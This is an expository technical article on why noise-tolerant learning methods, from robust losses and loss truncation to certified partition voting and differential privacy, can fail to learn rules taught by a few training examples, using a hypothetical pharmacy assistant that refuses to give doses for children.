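# How noise-tolerant learning can override rules taught by training examples

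## Rules taught by example and learners built to ignore bad examples

Machine learning replaces hand-written instructions with examples. A developer collects inputs paired with the answers the system should give, and a training procedure adjusts the system until its answers resemble the recorded ones. Some recorded answers are usually wrong, for instance because a person misread a picture or a script attached the wrong caption. Researchers have therefore built noise-tolerant learners, training methods designed so that a limited number of wrong examples has little effect on the result.

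Noise-tolerant learning methods can cause trouble when a developer uses a few examples to teach a rule. For example, a company may want its assistant to refuse one kind of request, even if it rarely comes up, so it adds a handful of conversations containing that refusal to the training data. Each of these conversations is a constraint example, which is a training example included to teach a rule that the system must follow even if the rule rarely applies. Because these examples are few and differ from the rest of the data, they resemble mistakes, and a learner built to ignore mistakes may fail to learn the rule.

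Developers of language models rely heavily on teaching by example. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) reported that, before the method it introduced, developers used written safety policies only to produce labels, and the model had to infer the policy from the labelled cases. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, still call fine-tuning on demonstrations the standard approach. Written descriptions help but do not fully replace demonstrations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), training a model on documents about a desired behaviour worked less well when no stage of training contained a direct example of it.

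### Requirement or evidence

A training example can be either a requirement or evidence. If it is a requirement, a system is acceptable only if it gives that answer to that input. If it is evidence, the answer is probably right but may be a mistake, so the learner should weigh it against the other examples. The input and answer are the same either way, so they don't show which the developer intended.

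In programming by example, a user supplies a few inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a synthesizer searches for a program that does the conversion. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the system behind Excel's Flash Fill, which Gulwani designed after finding that people on spreadsheet help forums mostly explained what they wanted by giving such examples. One table in the paper lists five phone numbers in mixed formats, next to the same numbers in a uniform format. Three have an area code. The other two don't, and their outputs begin with a default code, 425. The resulting program has one branch for complete numbers and another that adds 425. Only two rows teach the second branch, but a synthesizer that must satisfy every pair cannot leave it out, because the program would then get those rows wrong.

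Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, expressed the two readings as loss functions. A loss is a number that a search or a training run is meant to reduce, and it is larger when the result matches the recorded answers less well. Their 0/∞ loss is zero if the program reproduces every output and infinite otherwise, so a single violated example disqualifies a program. Their 0/1 loss counts the violated examples. They use it to define a task called "At Most k Wrong", which is to find the simplest program that violates no more than *k* of the examples. If this task is applied to the phone table with *k* = 2, the program that handles only complete numbers qualifies because it makes only two errors, and it is shorter than the two-branch program. The synthesizer therefore meets its specification by returning a program that leaves out the default area code.

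A second formulation by Handa and Rinard penalizes program size. It minimizes L + λC, where L is the loss, C the size of the program and λ a weight that the user picks. Under the 0/1 loss, adding a branch of size *s* lowers this total only if the branch corrects more than λ*s* examples. If λ is 0.2 and the branch has size 15, λ*s* is 3, so four rows are enough to justify the branch but two are not. Handa and Rinard also describe a cleaning step that treats every example the program gets wrong as corrupted and either deletes it or replaces its output with the program's own. If the learner has already rejected the rule, this step would delete or overwrite the two rows that recorded it.

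Noise tolerance can still be useful. Handa and Rinard took 16 text-conversion tasks with four to seven examples each and deleted one character from most or all of the outputs. With the 0/1 loss, the synthesizer needed between one and four intact outputs to find a program that was right on all the original examples. In one task, a single intact output among seven was enough, presumably because each of the other six was missing a different character and no short program reproduces that kind of damage. With a loss designed for single deletions, the synthesizer solved all 16 tasks without any intact outputs.

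That last result depends on a good guess about how the errors arose. Handa (2021) formalized this in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, where the probability of finding the intended program depends on how well the loss matches the process that produced the errors. Using a tolerant loss therefore means assuming something about where departures from the general pattern come from. Constraint examples violate that assumption because a developer put them there on purpose.

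The training pairs do not show which of them are meant strictly, so a person has to say, and there are at least two ways to arrange this. When a mostly correct specification contains a small mistake, Gulwani's system can compute the likely program and then report the suspected mistake to the user, who knows whether it was one. Handa and Rinard offer an option called "Forced Accuracy", in which the user marks a subset D′ of the data D, and the synthesizer minimizes its objective over all of D while keeping the loss on D′ at or below a bound *b*. With *b* = 0, the program must be right on every marked example but may still be wrong on others. The marked examples are then binding examples, meaning constraint examples that the training process is required to fit.

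Even an example that a system must follow leaves open what the system should do with other inputs. This problem of generalization is separate from whether the learner fits the examples at all. Li and colleagues trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same set of cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical conversations about cheese. The first went on to prefer cheaper items in art and transport, and the second to endorse more pro-American political positions.

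### Training, loss and wrong labels

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers to compute a probability for each possible answer. The standard loss on one example is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the recorded answer. With natural logarithms, the NLL is 0.11 when the recorded answer has probability 0.9, and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. Training lowers the average NLL over all the examples. For a language model, the answer is a string of word fragments, and its NLL is the sum of the fragments' NLLs. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model to reproduce example answers.

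Training minimizes an average, so it treats each example as evidence rather than a requirement, but that evidence can be strong. The slope of the NLL is 1/*p* in size, where *p* is the probability of the recorded answer, so by this measure an answer at 0.01 has ninety times as much influence as one at 0.9. Ordinary training can therefore pick up a small group of unusual examples, but it can pick up mistakes for the same reason. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025) point out in *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* that networks trained with standard losses tend to fit erroneous labels too.

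Label noise refers to training examples whose recorded answer is wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to human error, measurement error, subjective bias, and labels gathered from crowd workers or automatically from the web. In their formal model, a recorded label is wrong with probability η, the noise rate.

The share of wrong labels in real datasets can exceed 10%. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-annotated the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that has been the main benchmark for image classifiers since 2012. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of RVL-CDIP, a set of scanned documents sorted by type, that found error rates of about 10.5% overall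 and 31% for letters. The rate is lower in CoNLL-2003, a corpus of news text, where *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports that 1.2% of the name tags on words are wrong.

Noise figures for preference data, in which each example marks one of two answers as better, are much less reliable and depend partly on how strictly the labels are judged. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detection software over five such datasets. It flagged possible errors in 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, but no person checked them. In the audit in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), an AI model judged randomly drawn test pairs from HH-RLHF and faulted 18.4% of them, less than half the share the software flagged in the whole dataset. Three AI judges from different companies all agreed on only 48% of the pairs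 they reviewed.

Developers have good reason to use some form of noise tolerance, because wrong labels make models worse. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), removing the examples that an audit had flagged and then retraining raised test accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Removing the same number of random examples did not help. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with 10% incorrect answers was enough to sharply reduce its performance and safety.

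Many noise-tolerant methods treat a high loss as a sign of an error. Some use a robust loss, which limits or reduces the influence of examples that the model fits badly. Others use loss truncation, which leaves the highest-loss share of the examples out of training. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) collected the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Of those whose correct label could be settled, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. High loss is therefore a strong sign of a wrong label, but a filter that removed all these images would also have discarded hundreds of correctly labelled ones.

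### The pharmacy assistant

Suppose a company fine-tunes an assistant for a pharmacy on 10,000 conversations. In nearly all of them, a customer asks how much of a medicine to take and the assistant states a dose. In 20, the patient is a child, so the assistant declines to state a dose and refers the customer to the pharmacist. The company wants the assistant to follow this rule every time. Another 200 conversations contain scattered labelling errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or the dose of a different drug.

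The company suspects errors but does not know how many there are, so it drops the 300 worst-fitting conversations, 3% of the data. For simplicity, this example treats each answer as a single choice. Partway through training, the model might give an ordinary dose a probability of 0.9, a refusal 0.02 and an erroneous answer 0.01, for losses of 0.11, 3.9 and 4.6. The filter removes the 200 errors first, then all 20 refusals, then 80 ordinary conversations. If the company had guessed the number of errors exactly and dropped only 200 conversations, the refusals would have stayed in the data with these probabilities. If the model had instead given refusals a probability of 0.005, a loss of 5.3, dropping 200 conversations would have removed all the refusals and left 20 errors in.

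The company may not notice. On a test set with the same mix of conversations, an assistant that always states a dose is wrong about children in 0.2% of all cases, and removing 200 real errors may well improve accuracy by more than that.

The filter can drop all 20 conversations, but it won't necessarily do so. If the model has already learned to link children with refusals when the ranking takes place, the conversations have a low loss and the filter keeps them.

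### Rare, outvoted and surprising examples

A constraint example can resemble noise because it is rare, because conflicting examples outnumber it, or because the model assigns it a low probability. Each of these can be true of the pharmacy's 20 conversations without the others being true.

A rare example shows a situation with few or no others like it in the data. Suppose the 20 refusals are the only conversations about children among the 10,000, and the model initially gives a refusal a probability of 0.5. No other example contradicts the rule, and the starting loss is a modest 0.69. The risk is that the model learns the rule too late. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* starts from the observation that training first fits what many examples share and only later what few of them have. The model can learn to state a dose from thousands of other conversations and do the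 same for children before it has learned what sets them apart. A company that stops training early to avoid memorizing errors may stop before the model has learned the rule.

An outvoted example is one that most of the similar examples contradict. Suppose 60 more conversations about children state a dose, perhaps because they date from before the company adopted its rule. Children now appear in 80 conversations, and if nothing else distinguishes the 20 that refuse from the 60 that state a dose, the model that minimizes the average NLL gives a refusal a probability of 20/80, or 0.25. An assistant that always picks its most probable answer will then state a dose in every conversation about a child. Ordinary training produces this result without a robust loss or filter. By the company's rule the 60 are the errors, but they agree with one another, unlike the scattered deletions that Handa and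 Rinard's synthesizer overcame. Errors in real data can agree in this way too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* describes errors that follow patterns within categories, and those among letters cluster at the boundary with memos.

A surprising example is one whose recorded answer the current model gives a low probability, and which therefore has a high loss. Surprise depends on the model as much as on the data. Suppose two different models start training on the same 20 conversations. One has already had safety training and gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, so the loss is 0.11 and a loss-based filter would not exclude them. The other learned from text in which people answer dosage questions freely. It gives the refusal a probability of 0.01, so the loss starts at 4.6, the same as for the errors. Common examples can be surprising too. Two thousand consistent refusals would also start at 4.6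 under the second model, though ordinary training would soon bring that down.

Methods differ in which of these properties they respond to. Loss truncation responds to surprise. Methods that compare each example with its neighbours respond to whether it is outvoted. Pan and colleagues' training method, for example, leaves out preferences that contradict those attached to similar texts. A preference for simple solutions, such as the penalty on program size in Handa and Rinard's objective, works against rare examples, because an extra rule that fits only a few examples does little to offset its penalty. One method may therefore learn from an example that another ignores. At a probability of 0.25, the outvoted refusals have a loss of 1.4, well below the scattered errors' 4.6, so a filter that drops exactly 200 conversations would keep all 20 refusals. The assistant would still state doses for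 children, because the refusals would still be outvoted.

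## What robustness guarantees imply for small sets of examples

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain useful when part of the data is bad. Its guarantees limit how much a few examples can change a result. If the guarantee is strong enough, a small set of constraint examples cannot change what a system does. Many methods called "robust" have weaker guarantees or none, so this conclusion does not apply to them.

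### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Peter Huber gave the field its standard model of bad data in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964). In his contamination model, a share 1 − ε of the data comes from a well-behaved distribution F₀, such as a bell curve, and the remaining share ε comes from some other distribution H:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

The statistician wants to estimate the centre of F₀ but doesn't know which values came from H. H can be any distribution, and its values may come from broken instruments, typing errors or accurate observations of something rare. The sample mean can be far off because it includes the mean of H with weight ε, and H may lie arbitrarily far from F₀. Huber's paper presents estimators intermediate between the mean and the median.

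Two measures describe how an estimator responds to such data, and Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, defines both. The influence function is the rate at which an estimate T changes when a tiny share *t* of the data moves to a value *x*:

IF(x) = lim (t → 0) [T((1 − t)F + tΔₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here Δₓ stands for data concentrated entirely at *x*. For the mean, the influence is the distance from the mean to *x*, so it grows without limit. For the median of a standard bell curve, the influence is 1.25 for every *x* above the centre, whether *x* is 0.1 or 1,000, and −1.25 for every *x* below it.

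The breakdown point is the largest share of the values that someone can replace with arbitrary numbers while the shift in the estimate stays bounded. It is zero for the mean. For the median it approaches one half as the dataset grows, and no translation-invariant estimator does better. (An estimator is translation-invariant if adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate.)

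### Ten temperature readings

Suppose eight sensors in a cold store read 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees, and two more in one corner read 40. Those two sensors may be broken, or a machine in that corner may be overheating.

One way to estimate the typical temperature is the trimmed mean, which here drops the two lowest and two highest readings and averages the rest. The Huber estimator is the value *t* at which the upward and downward pulls of the readings cancel out. Each reading's pull equals its distance from *t*, capped here at 5. A redescending estimator uses a pull that falls back to zero as the distance grows. The one here matches the Huber pull up to a distance of 10, then weakens steadily to zero at 15.

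| Estimator | Eight readings only | Two more at 20 | Two more at 40 | Two more at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 12 | 16 | 88 |
| Median | 10 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 10 | 11.17 | 11.17 | 11.17 |
| Huber | 10 | 11.29 | 11.29 | 11.29 |
| Redescending | 10 | 11.29 | 10 | 10 |

An estimator can tolerate contamination and still be affected by it. The median has the highest possible breakdown point, yet two readings of 40 raise it from 10 to 11.5. It tolerates them only in that raising them to 400 has no further effect. The Huber estimator gives each 40 the maximum pull of 5, so they still raise the estimate. The trimmed mean discards both 40s, but it also discards the 6 and the 7, so it rises too.

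The redescending estimator gives the 40s no influence. If the two extra readings are 20 instead, however, they have as much influence as they do under the Huber estimator. The redescending estimator's equation also has a second solution at 40, because both hot readings are 40 and the other eight have no influence there. A computer may find either solution, depending on where its search starts.

Contamination can shift every translation-invariant estimator. Loh shows that if F₀ is a bell curve, contaminating a share ε of the data can shift the median by at most Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. The limit is 0.14 for 10% contamination and 0.0025 for 0.2%, the share of refusals in the pharmacy's data. No translation-invariant estimator has a smaller worst case. If the limit is *b*, two distributions of identical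 shape can lie 2*b* apart and both be contaminated versions of the same F₀. A translation-invariant estimator gives answers 2*b* apart on them, so at least one answer is off by *b* or more.

A bounded shift often has no effect on a yes-or-no decision. If the store's alarm goes off above 13 degrees, two readings of 40 trigger it only if the system uses the mean. If the alarm goes off above 11, they also trigger it if the system uses the median, the trimmed mean or the Huber estimator, because the original estimate of 10 was already close to the threshold.

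In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) measure how close such a decision is. Their threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that must change to move an estimate by a chosen amount. Replacing one of the original eight readings can move the median by 1.5 degrees, while moving it without limit requires replacing four. Ke and Avella Medina also apply the idea to statistical tests, measuring how much of the data must change to reverse a test's result.

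### The stability argument

An assistant's choice between answering and refusing is also a yes-or-no decision. Let D be a training set with no examples of a certain rule, and let D⁺ be D plus *k* constraint examples for that rule. Let A(D, x) be the answer a learner gives to input *x* after training on D. The learner is *k*-stable at D on *x* if no set of up to *k* additions or removals changes that answer.

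The proof takes one step. D⁺ differs from D by *k* examples, so *k*-stability means A(D⁺, x) = A(D, x). Suppose the correct answer is to state a dose under D, which lacks the rule, and to refuse under D⁺, which includes it. The learner gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

A better way of telling rules from errors would not help, because the guarantee covers every set of *k* examples, including carefully chosen ones. A learner that recognized the constraint examples and acted on them would no longer be *k*-stable on that input.

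The argument assumes that the rule reaches the learner only through those *k* examples. It does not apply when the user marks those examples as binding with Handa and Rinard's Forced Accuracy option, because a guarantee can then cover only changes to the unmarked ones. Stability can also protect a rule. If the model already refuses because of earlier training or many examples, the same guarantee prevents *k* bad examples from undoing the refusal.

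If *k* examples change a learner's answer, the learner is not stable against *k* changes on that input. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/*n* bad examples in a training set of size N.

They proved it for several cases, including one in which the labels of *m* different inputs are unrelated and the learner has to memorize each one. In that case, *n* is at least proportional to *m*. If a dataset of 10,000 examples covers 500 such inputs equally, each input has about 20 examples, and changing roughly that many is enough to reduce any learner to guessing on one of the inputs. This result assumes that the learner gets the labels from the data, so if someone swaps two labels for an input throughout the training set, the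 learner's predictions must swap too. A rule that a learner can only memorize from 20 examples therefore cannot have much protection against 20 bad ones.

### Certified partition voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, built a learner with the kind of guarantee that the stability argument needs. They designed it to defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns an example's content into a number, assigns each example to one of many groups. A separate model trains on each group, and the system gives the answer that receives the most votes from these models. Adding or removing one example changes only one group, so it changes at most one vote.

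The result changes only if the gap between the top two answers closes, and each changed vote narrows that gap by at most two. The answer therefore stays the same as long as the total number of additions and removals is no more than half the gap, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

Suppose 1,000 models, each trained on a separate group of examples, vote on an answer, and 900 state a dose for a child while 100 refuse. Adding 20 refusals to the training data changes at most 20 votes, so the dose still wins by at least 880 to 120. With 10,000 conversations, each model trains on about ten, and about 980 of the models train on none of the new refusals. Reversing the result takes more than 400 changed votes. Even if one refusal were enough to change a model's vote, the developer would need about 590 of them, because a hash that assigns examples to groups at random would put some in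 groups whose models already refuse.

Levine and Feizi measured how many additions or removals their system could withstand on at least half of the test images. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the system withstood 448 with 1,200 voters and was 95.9% accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, it withstood nine with 50 voters and was 70% accurate. Using 1,000 voters lowered accuracy to 45% because each model had too few photographs to learn from. Twenty constraint examples are therefore far too few to change a typical answer on MNIST, but the guarantee does not rule out such a change on CIFAR-10.

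The guarantees are stronger when models need less data. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can change labels but not images. All the voters shared features learned from the unlabelled photographs, and only the labels were split among them. With 1,000 voters, the predictions for at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images withstood 392 changed labels, and accuracy was 89%. This robustness is good for security, but it also means that a developer who tried to teach a rule by relabelling 20 photographs would usually fail.

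*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended partition voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software tool use among 500 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its 100 examples. For the median test request, no change to fewer than 249 examples could make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single copy, but running them in parallel would remove the delay.

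Their experiment on HH-RLHF, a preference dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, concerns refusals more directly. They trained language models on these preferences using direct preference optimization (DPO), then checked whether changes to the data could alter the first word fragment of an answer, because a reply that begins with "Sorry" tends to go differently from one that begins with "Sure". With a plain majority vote among 20 models, the first fragment was guaranteed to stay the same after nine changed examples for 46% of prompts with OLMo-1B and 10% with Gemma2-2B. Such a vote can never guarantee robustness to more than nine changes, so 20 well-placed refusals might change even a unanimous answer.

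### The bound from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single record from the output of a computation. It applies to learners that use randomness, so that training twice on the same data can produce different models. A learner has pure differential privacy with parameter ε (unrelated to the contamination share above) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

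P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S).

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) uses this property as a defence against poisoning. Changing one example in a dataset multiplies the probability by at most e^ε, so changing *k* examples in D, one at a time, multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose that, without examples of the rule, 1% of differentially private training runs with ε = 0.1 produce a model that refuses to state a dose for a child. Adding 20 examples of refusal multiplies this probability by at most e², or about 7.4, so at most about 7.4% of runs can produce such a model. Reaching 50% would take at least 40 examples. Differential privacy does not guarantee that the answer stays the same, as partition voting can, but it can still make a small set of examples very unlikely to establish a rule.

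The bound quickly becomes useless as ε grows. With 20 examples and a starting probability of 1%, the upper limit passes 100% once ε exceeds 0.23. The guide *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) classes values up to 1 as strong privacy and describes values up to 10 as widely used for generating synthetic data. At ε = 1, the factor for 20 examples is e²⁰, about 485 million, so even what the guide classes as strong privacy does not rule out a complete change of behaviour.

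Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model trained with differential privacy from the start, has an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 word fragments. At ε = 2, changing three sequences multiplies the limit by about 400, which raises a limit of 1% to above 100%. The guarantee also has a small additive allowance, δ, which weakens it slightly further. Some official uses have a far larger ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives an ε of 17.14 for a file from the 2020 US Census, at which changing one record multiplies the limit by about 28 million.

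Even when the bound is uninformative, 20 examples may not change the model. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, poisoning attacks had less effect than the theory allowed, which suggests that private training may resist small sets of examples more than its guarantee proves. The VaultGemma team likewise found no memorized training text in its model. At ordinary values of ε, finding out whether a private learner follows a rare rule requires measurement.

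### Methods without such a guarantee

Most deep-learning methods that researchers call robust have no proof that *k* examples cannot change a particular answer. According to Ghitu and Wicker, earlier defences of language models against poisoning, including detectors for suspicious data and the merging of several models, are largely heuristic. The stability argument does not establish whether methods without such a proof can learn a rule from a few examples.

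A robust loss resembles the Huber estimator in limiting the influence of each badly fitted example, but its limit applies only to a single training step. Training uses the same example many times, and each update changes the model that the next one starts from, so small influences can add up to a different answer. Differentially private training also limits each example's contribution to an update, but it adds random noise too, and the proof of its guarantee depends on that noise.

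Other methods guarantee a level of average accuracy. Levine and Feizi distinguish these guarantees from guarantees about individual inputs, and the stability argument requires the second kind. In the pharmacy's case, an assistant could meet a guarantee of 99% average accuracy whether it always or never followed the rule about children.

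## Telling a rare rule from an error

Most learners have no stability guarantee, so 20 examples may be enough to change their answers. A learner should act on those 20 only if something in the data distinguishes a rare rule from scattered mistakes. The pharmacy's conversations contain such information, but a learner can use it only by grouping the conversations in the right way.

### One deviation and twenty

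Of the pharmacy's 10,000 conversations, 220 depart from the usual pattern. Of these, 20 are intended refusals and 200 are errors. Given only that a conversation departs from the pattern, the probability that it is an intended refusal is 20/220, or about 9%. A learner that classified each conversation separately would do best to treat all 220 as errors.

Grouping the conversations by subject reverses the conclusion. Errors affect 2% of the conversations. If they occur at random, the chance that all 20 conversations about children contain one is 0.02²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁴. Random error cannot plausibly explain the refusals, so the learner should conclude that something different applies to children.

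Far fewer than 20 departures would be enough. Suppose the learner starts with odds of one in a million that a particular feature, such as the patient being a child, has its own rule. A departure is certain if the rule exists and has a 2% chance otherwise, so each one multiplies the odds by 50. The odds are still only about 1 to 8 after three departures, but they rise to about 6 to 1 after four and 300 to 1 after five.

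This works only if the learner groups by age. If it groups by medicine instead, each of ten medicines might have 1,000 conversations, two of them about children. Errors alone would produce about 20 departures per medicine, give or take four, and the refusals raise that to 22, which is within the normal range. If the learner instead picks out the 200 conversations in which customers ask on someone else's behalf, including all 20 about children, about 24 depart from the pattern, compared with the four expected from errors alone. Random errors would produce that many less than once in a hundred billion times, so the learner has good evidence of a rule. But 88% of the conversations in the group still give a dose, so a learner that follows the group's majority will give a dose for children too.

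The learner also cannot try every possible group of conversations and keep the striking ones. The 200 errors contain about 10²⁷ sets of 20, and every conversation in each set departs from the pattern, so they would all look striking. The calculation is meaningful only if the groups are chosen without using the answers they are supposed to explain, for example by using features the model learned in earlier training.

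Even grouping the examples correctly doesn't always distinguish a rare rule from an error. A lone refusal about the only child in the data has just a 2% chance of being a random error, but if 500 topics each came up once, about ten of them would contain errors. If 20 of 80 conversations about children contain refusals, the chance of that happening at random is about 10⁻¹⁶, so there are clearly two kinds of answer. But the calculation doesn't show that the company wants the refusals, and most of the conversations contain the other kind of answer.

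The calculation can rule out independent errors, but not systematic errors, which have a common cause. If a faulty script had pasted a refusal into every conversation that mentions a child, all 20 conversations would contain a refusal, and the calculated probability of random error would be just as small.

### Why accuracy can require fitting single examples

A single unusual example is hard to interpret, so a cautious learner might ignore all such examples. Feldman (2019) showed in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that this can make a learner substantially less accurate.

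In Feldman's theory, data come from many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed in different settings. A few are common and many are rare. The learner isn't given their frequencies, and it often cannot predict the right answer for a subpopulation without an example from it. In a dataset of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. Feldman calls such a subpopulation "atypical" if its true frequency is around 1/*n*, and an "outlier" if it is much rarer. Fitting an atypical example improves future accuracy by about 1/*n*, whereas fitting an outlier improves it by almost nothing. A single example looks the same in both cases, so the learner has to fit both to gain the accuracy that atypical examples provide.

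The main theorem puts a price on each example the learner fails to fit. If it gets the answer wrong for an input that appeared ℓ times, its expected error rises above the best achievable level by

τ_ℓ = E[α^(ℓ+1) (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)] / E[α^ℓ (1 − α)^(n−ℓ)]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over the frequencies that were possible before anyone saw the data. The ratio is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared ℓ times in *n* examples. A mistake on such a subpopulation therefore adds that frequency to the expected error on future examples.

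Feldman calculated how much not fitting one-of-a-kind examples raises a learner's error rate when items follow a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 items and *n* = 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one of a kind, and failing to fit one raises the error rate by about 0.47/*n*. In a problem with ten equally common classes, a learner that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%. Later experiments by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang supported the theory. The examples that image classifiers had memorized were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but atypical images, and removing them significantly lowered accuracy.

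Memorizing a rare example can also help a model with new cases. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, analysed linear models whose inputs combine several features, some of which occur only once in training. Without label noise, a model that fits its training data can learn most of these rare features and predict well on combinations it has never seen. With noise, the error grows with the noise variance and the number of rare features, because there are no other examples to average out a mistake. They also trained image networks to add up three symbols, some of which had appeared only once. Suitably designed networks that had memorized the training data could handle sums containing two of these rare symbols. They did much worse under strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, which prevented memorization.

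Feldman's basic model assumes that all labels are correct. An extension allows errors, but multiplies the accuracy lost from not fitting a one-off example by a margin. This margin is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. Feldman expects it to be large in standard benchmarks, where errors are uncommon and mostly affect difficult examples. But for an isolated departure in the pharmacy's data, the recorded answer has a 9% chance of being right and an ordinary dose about 91%. The margin is therefore negative, and the theory gives no reason to fit the example.

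That result again depends on how the conversations are grouped. If conversations about children form their own subpopulation, the refusal is the only evidence about how to answer them, and the case for fitting it is much stronger. If they belong with dosage questions in general, thousands of conversations contradict the refusal. Feldman notes that when a mislabelled example has many similar neighbours, memorizing it is unnecessary and can do harm.

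The theory also measures only average accuracy, so it gives almost no reason to fit an example of a situation that comes up once in ten million conversations, however important the rule for that situation is.

### What else could separate them

*SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of research on memorization, describes mislabelled examples and useful examples from rare groups as statistically indistinguishable during training. However, only a useful example improves the prediction for at least one test example. The pharmacy could use this difference only if its test set included conversations involving children, with correct answers. A random test set of 500 conversations would contain one such conversation on average.

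Another possibility is to watch how the model's predictions change during training. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, for photographs of skin lesions. Entropy fell steadily for correctly labelled images overall and stayed high for mislabelled ones. Entropy alone could not reliably separate mislabelled images from correctly labelled ones that were hard to classify, but adding a second statistic, which the paper calls alignment, helped.

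For methods like this, photographs contain more evidence of the correct label than the pharmacy's conversations do. Even a difficult photograph of a mole still shows a mole. A parent's question about a dose may contain no sign that the right answer is to refuse, because the reason for refusing is the company's policy.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize existing research for not distinguishing valid unusual examples from erroneous ones. They propose separating three kinds of rarity: classes with few examples, unusual examples within a class, and noise. A constraint example can be of the first kind if its answer is rare in the whole dataset, or the second if its answer is rare only in its context.

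### Inputs that appear several times

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) studies how the effect of noise-tolerant training changes with the number of times an input appears. There, an input appears *l* times, and each label is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others. The *l* appearances can also represent *l* similar examples. A network that memorizes these labels gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of them.

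One of the methods Liu examined is loss correction, which uses the estimated error rates to adjust the loss. Averaged over random errors, the adjusted loss equals the loss on the correct labels. With two possible answers and the same error rate for both, this amounts to replacing an answer's share *p* of the labels with

(p − e) / (1 − 2e)

and capping the result at 0 and 1. If *e* is 0.2 and four of five labels agree, their share rises from 0.8 to 1. A share of 0.4 falls to 0.33. The correction strengthens whichever answer has the majority, so it helps if most of the labels are right and does harm if most are wrong.

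The number of appearances needed follows from the chance of a correct majority. Let each label count as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that the expected average is 1 − *e*. The majority is right if the actual average is above 1/2. For that to fail, the average must fall short of its expected value by at least 1/2 − *e*. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average of independent values strays far from its expectation, gives

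P(average ≤ 1/2) ≤ exp(−2l(1/2 − e)²)

To keep this probability at or below δ, it is enough that

l ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2(1/2 − e)²)

With δ = 0.05, the formula requires 17 appearances at an error rate of 0.2 and 150 at 0.4. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that seven appearances are enough at 0.2 and about 65 at 0.4. The number still grows quickly as the error rate approaches one half. With three appearances and an error rate of 0.4, exactly two labels are wrong 29% of the time, in which case loss correction strengthens the wrong answer.

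For an input that appears once, loss correction keeps the recorded label, because that label has a share of 1 and the formula leaves a share of 1 unchanged. Label smoothing, another method in Liu's analysis, weakens the label by mixing it with an even spread over all the answers. With two answers and a mixing weight of 0.2, a recorded refusal becomes a target of 0.9 for refusing and 0.1 for stating a dose, so refusing is still the preferred answer. Some noise-tolerant methods therefore keep single examples, but loss correction does so whether the example teaches a constraint or is an error.

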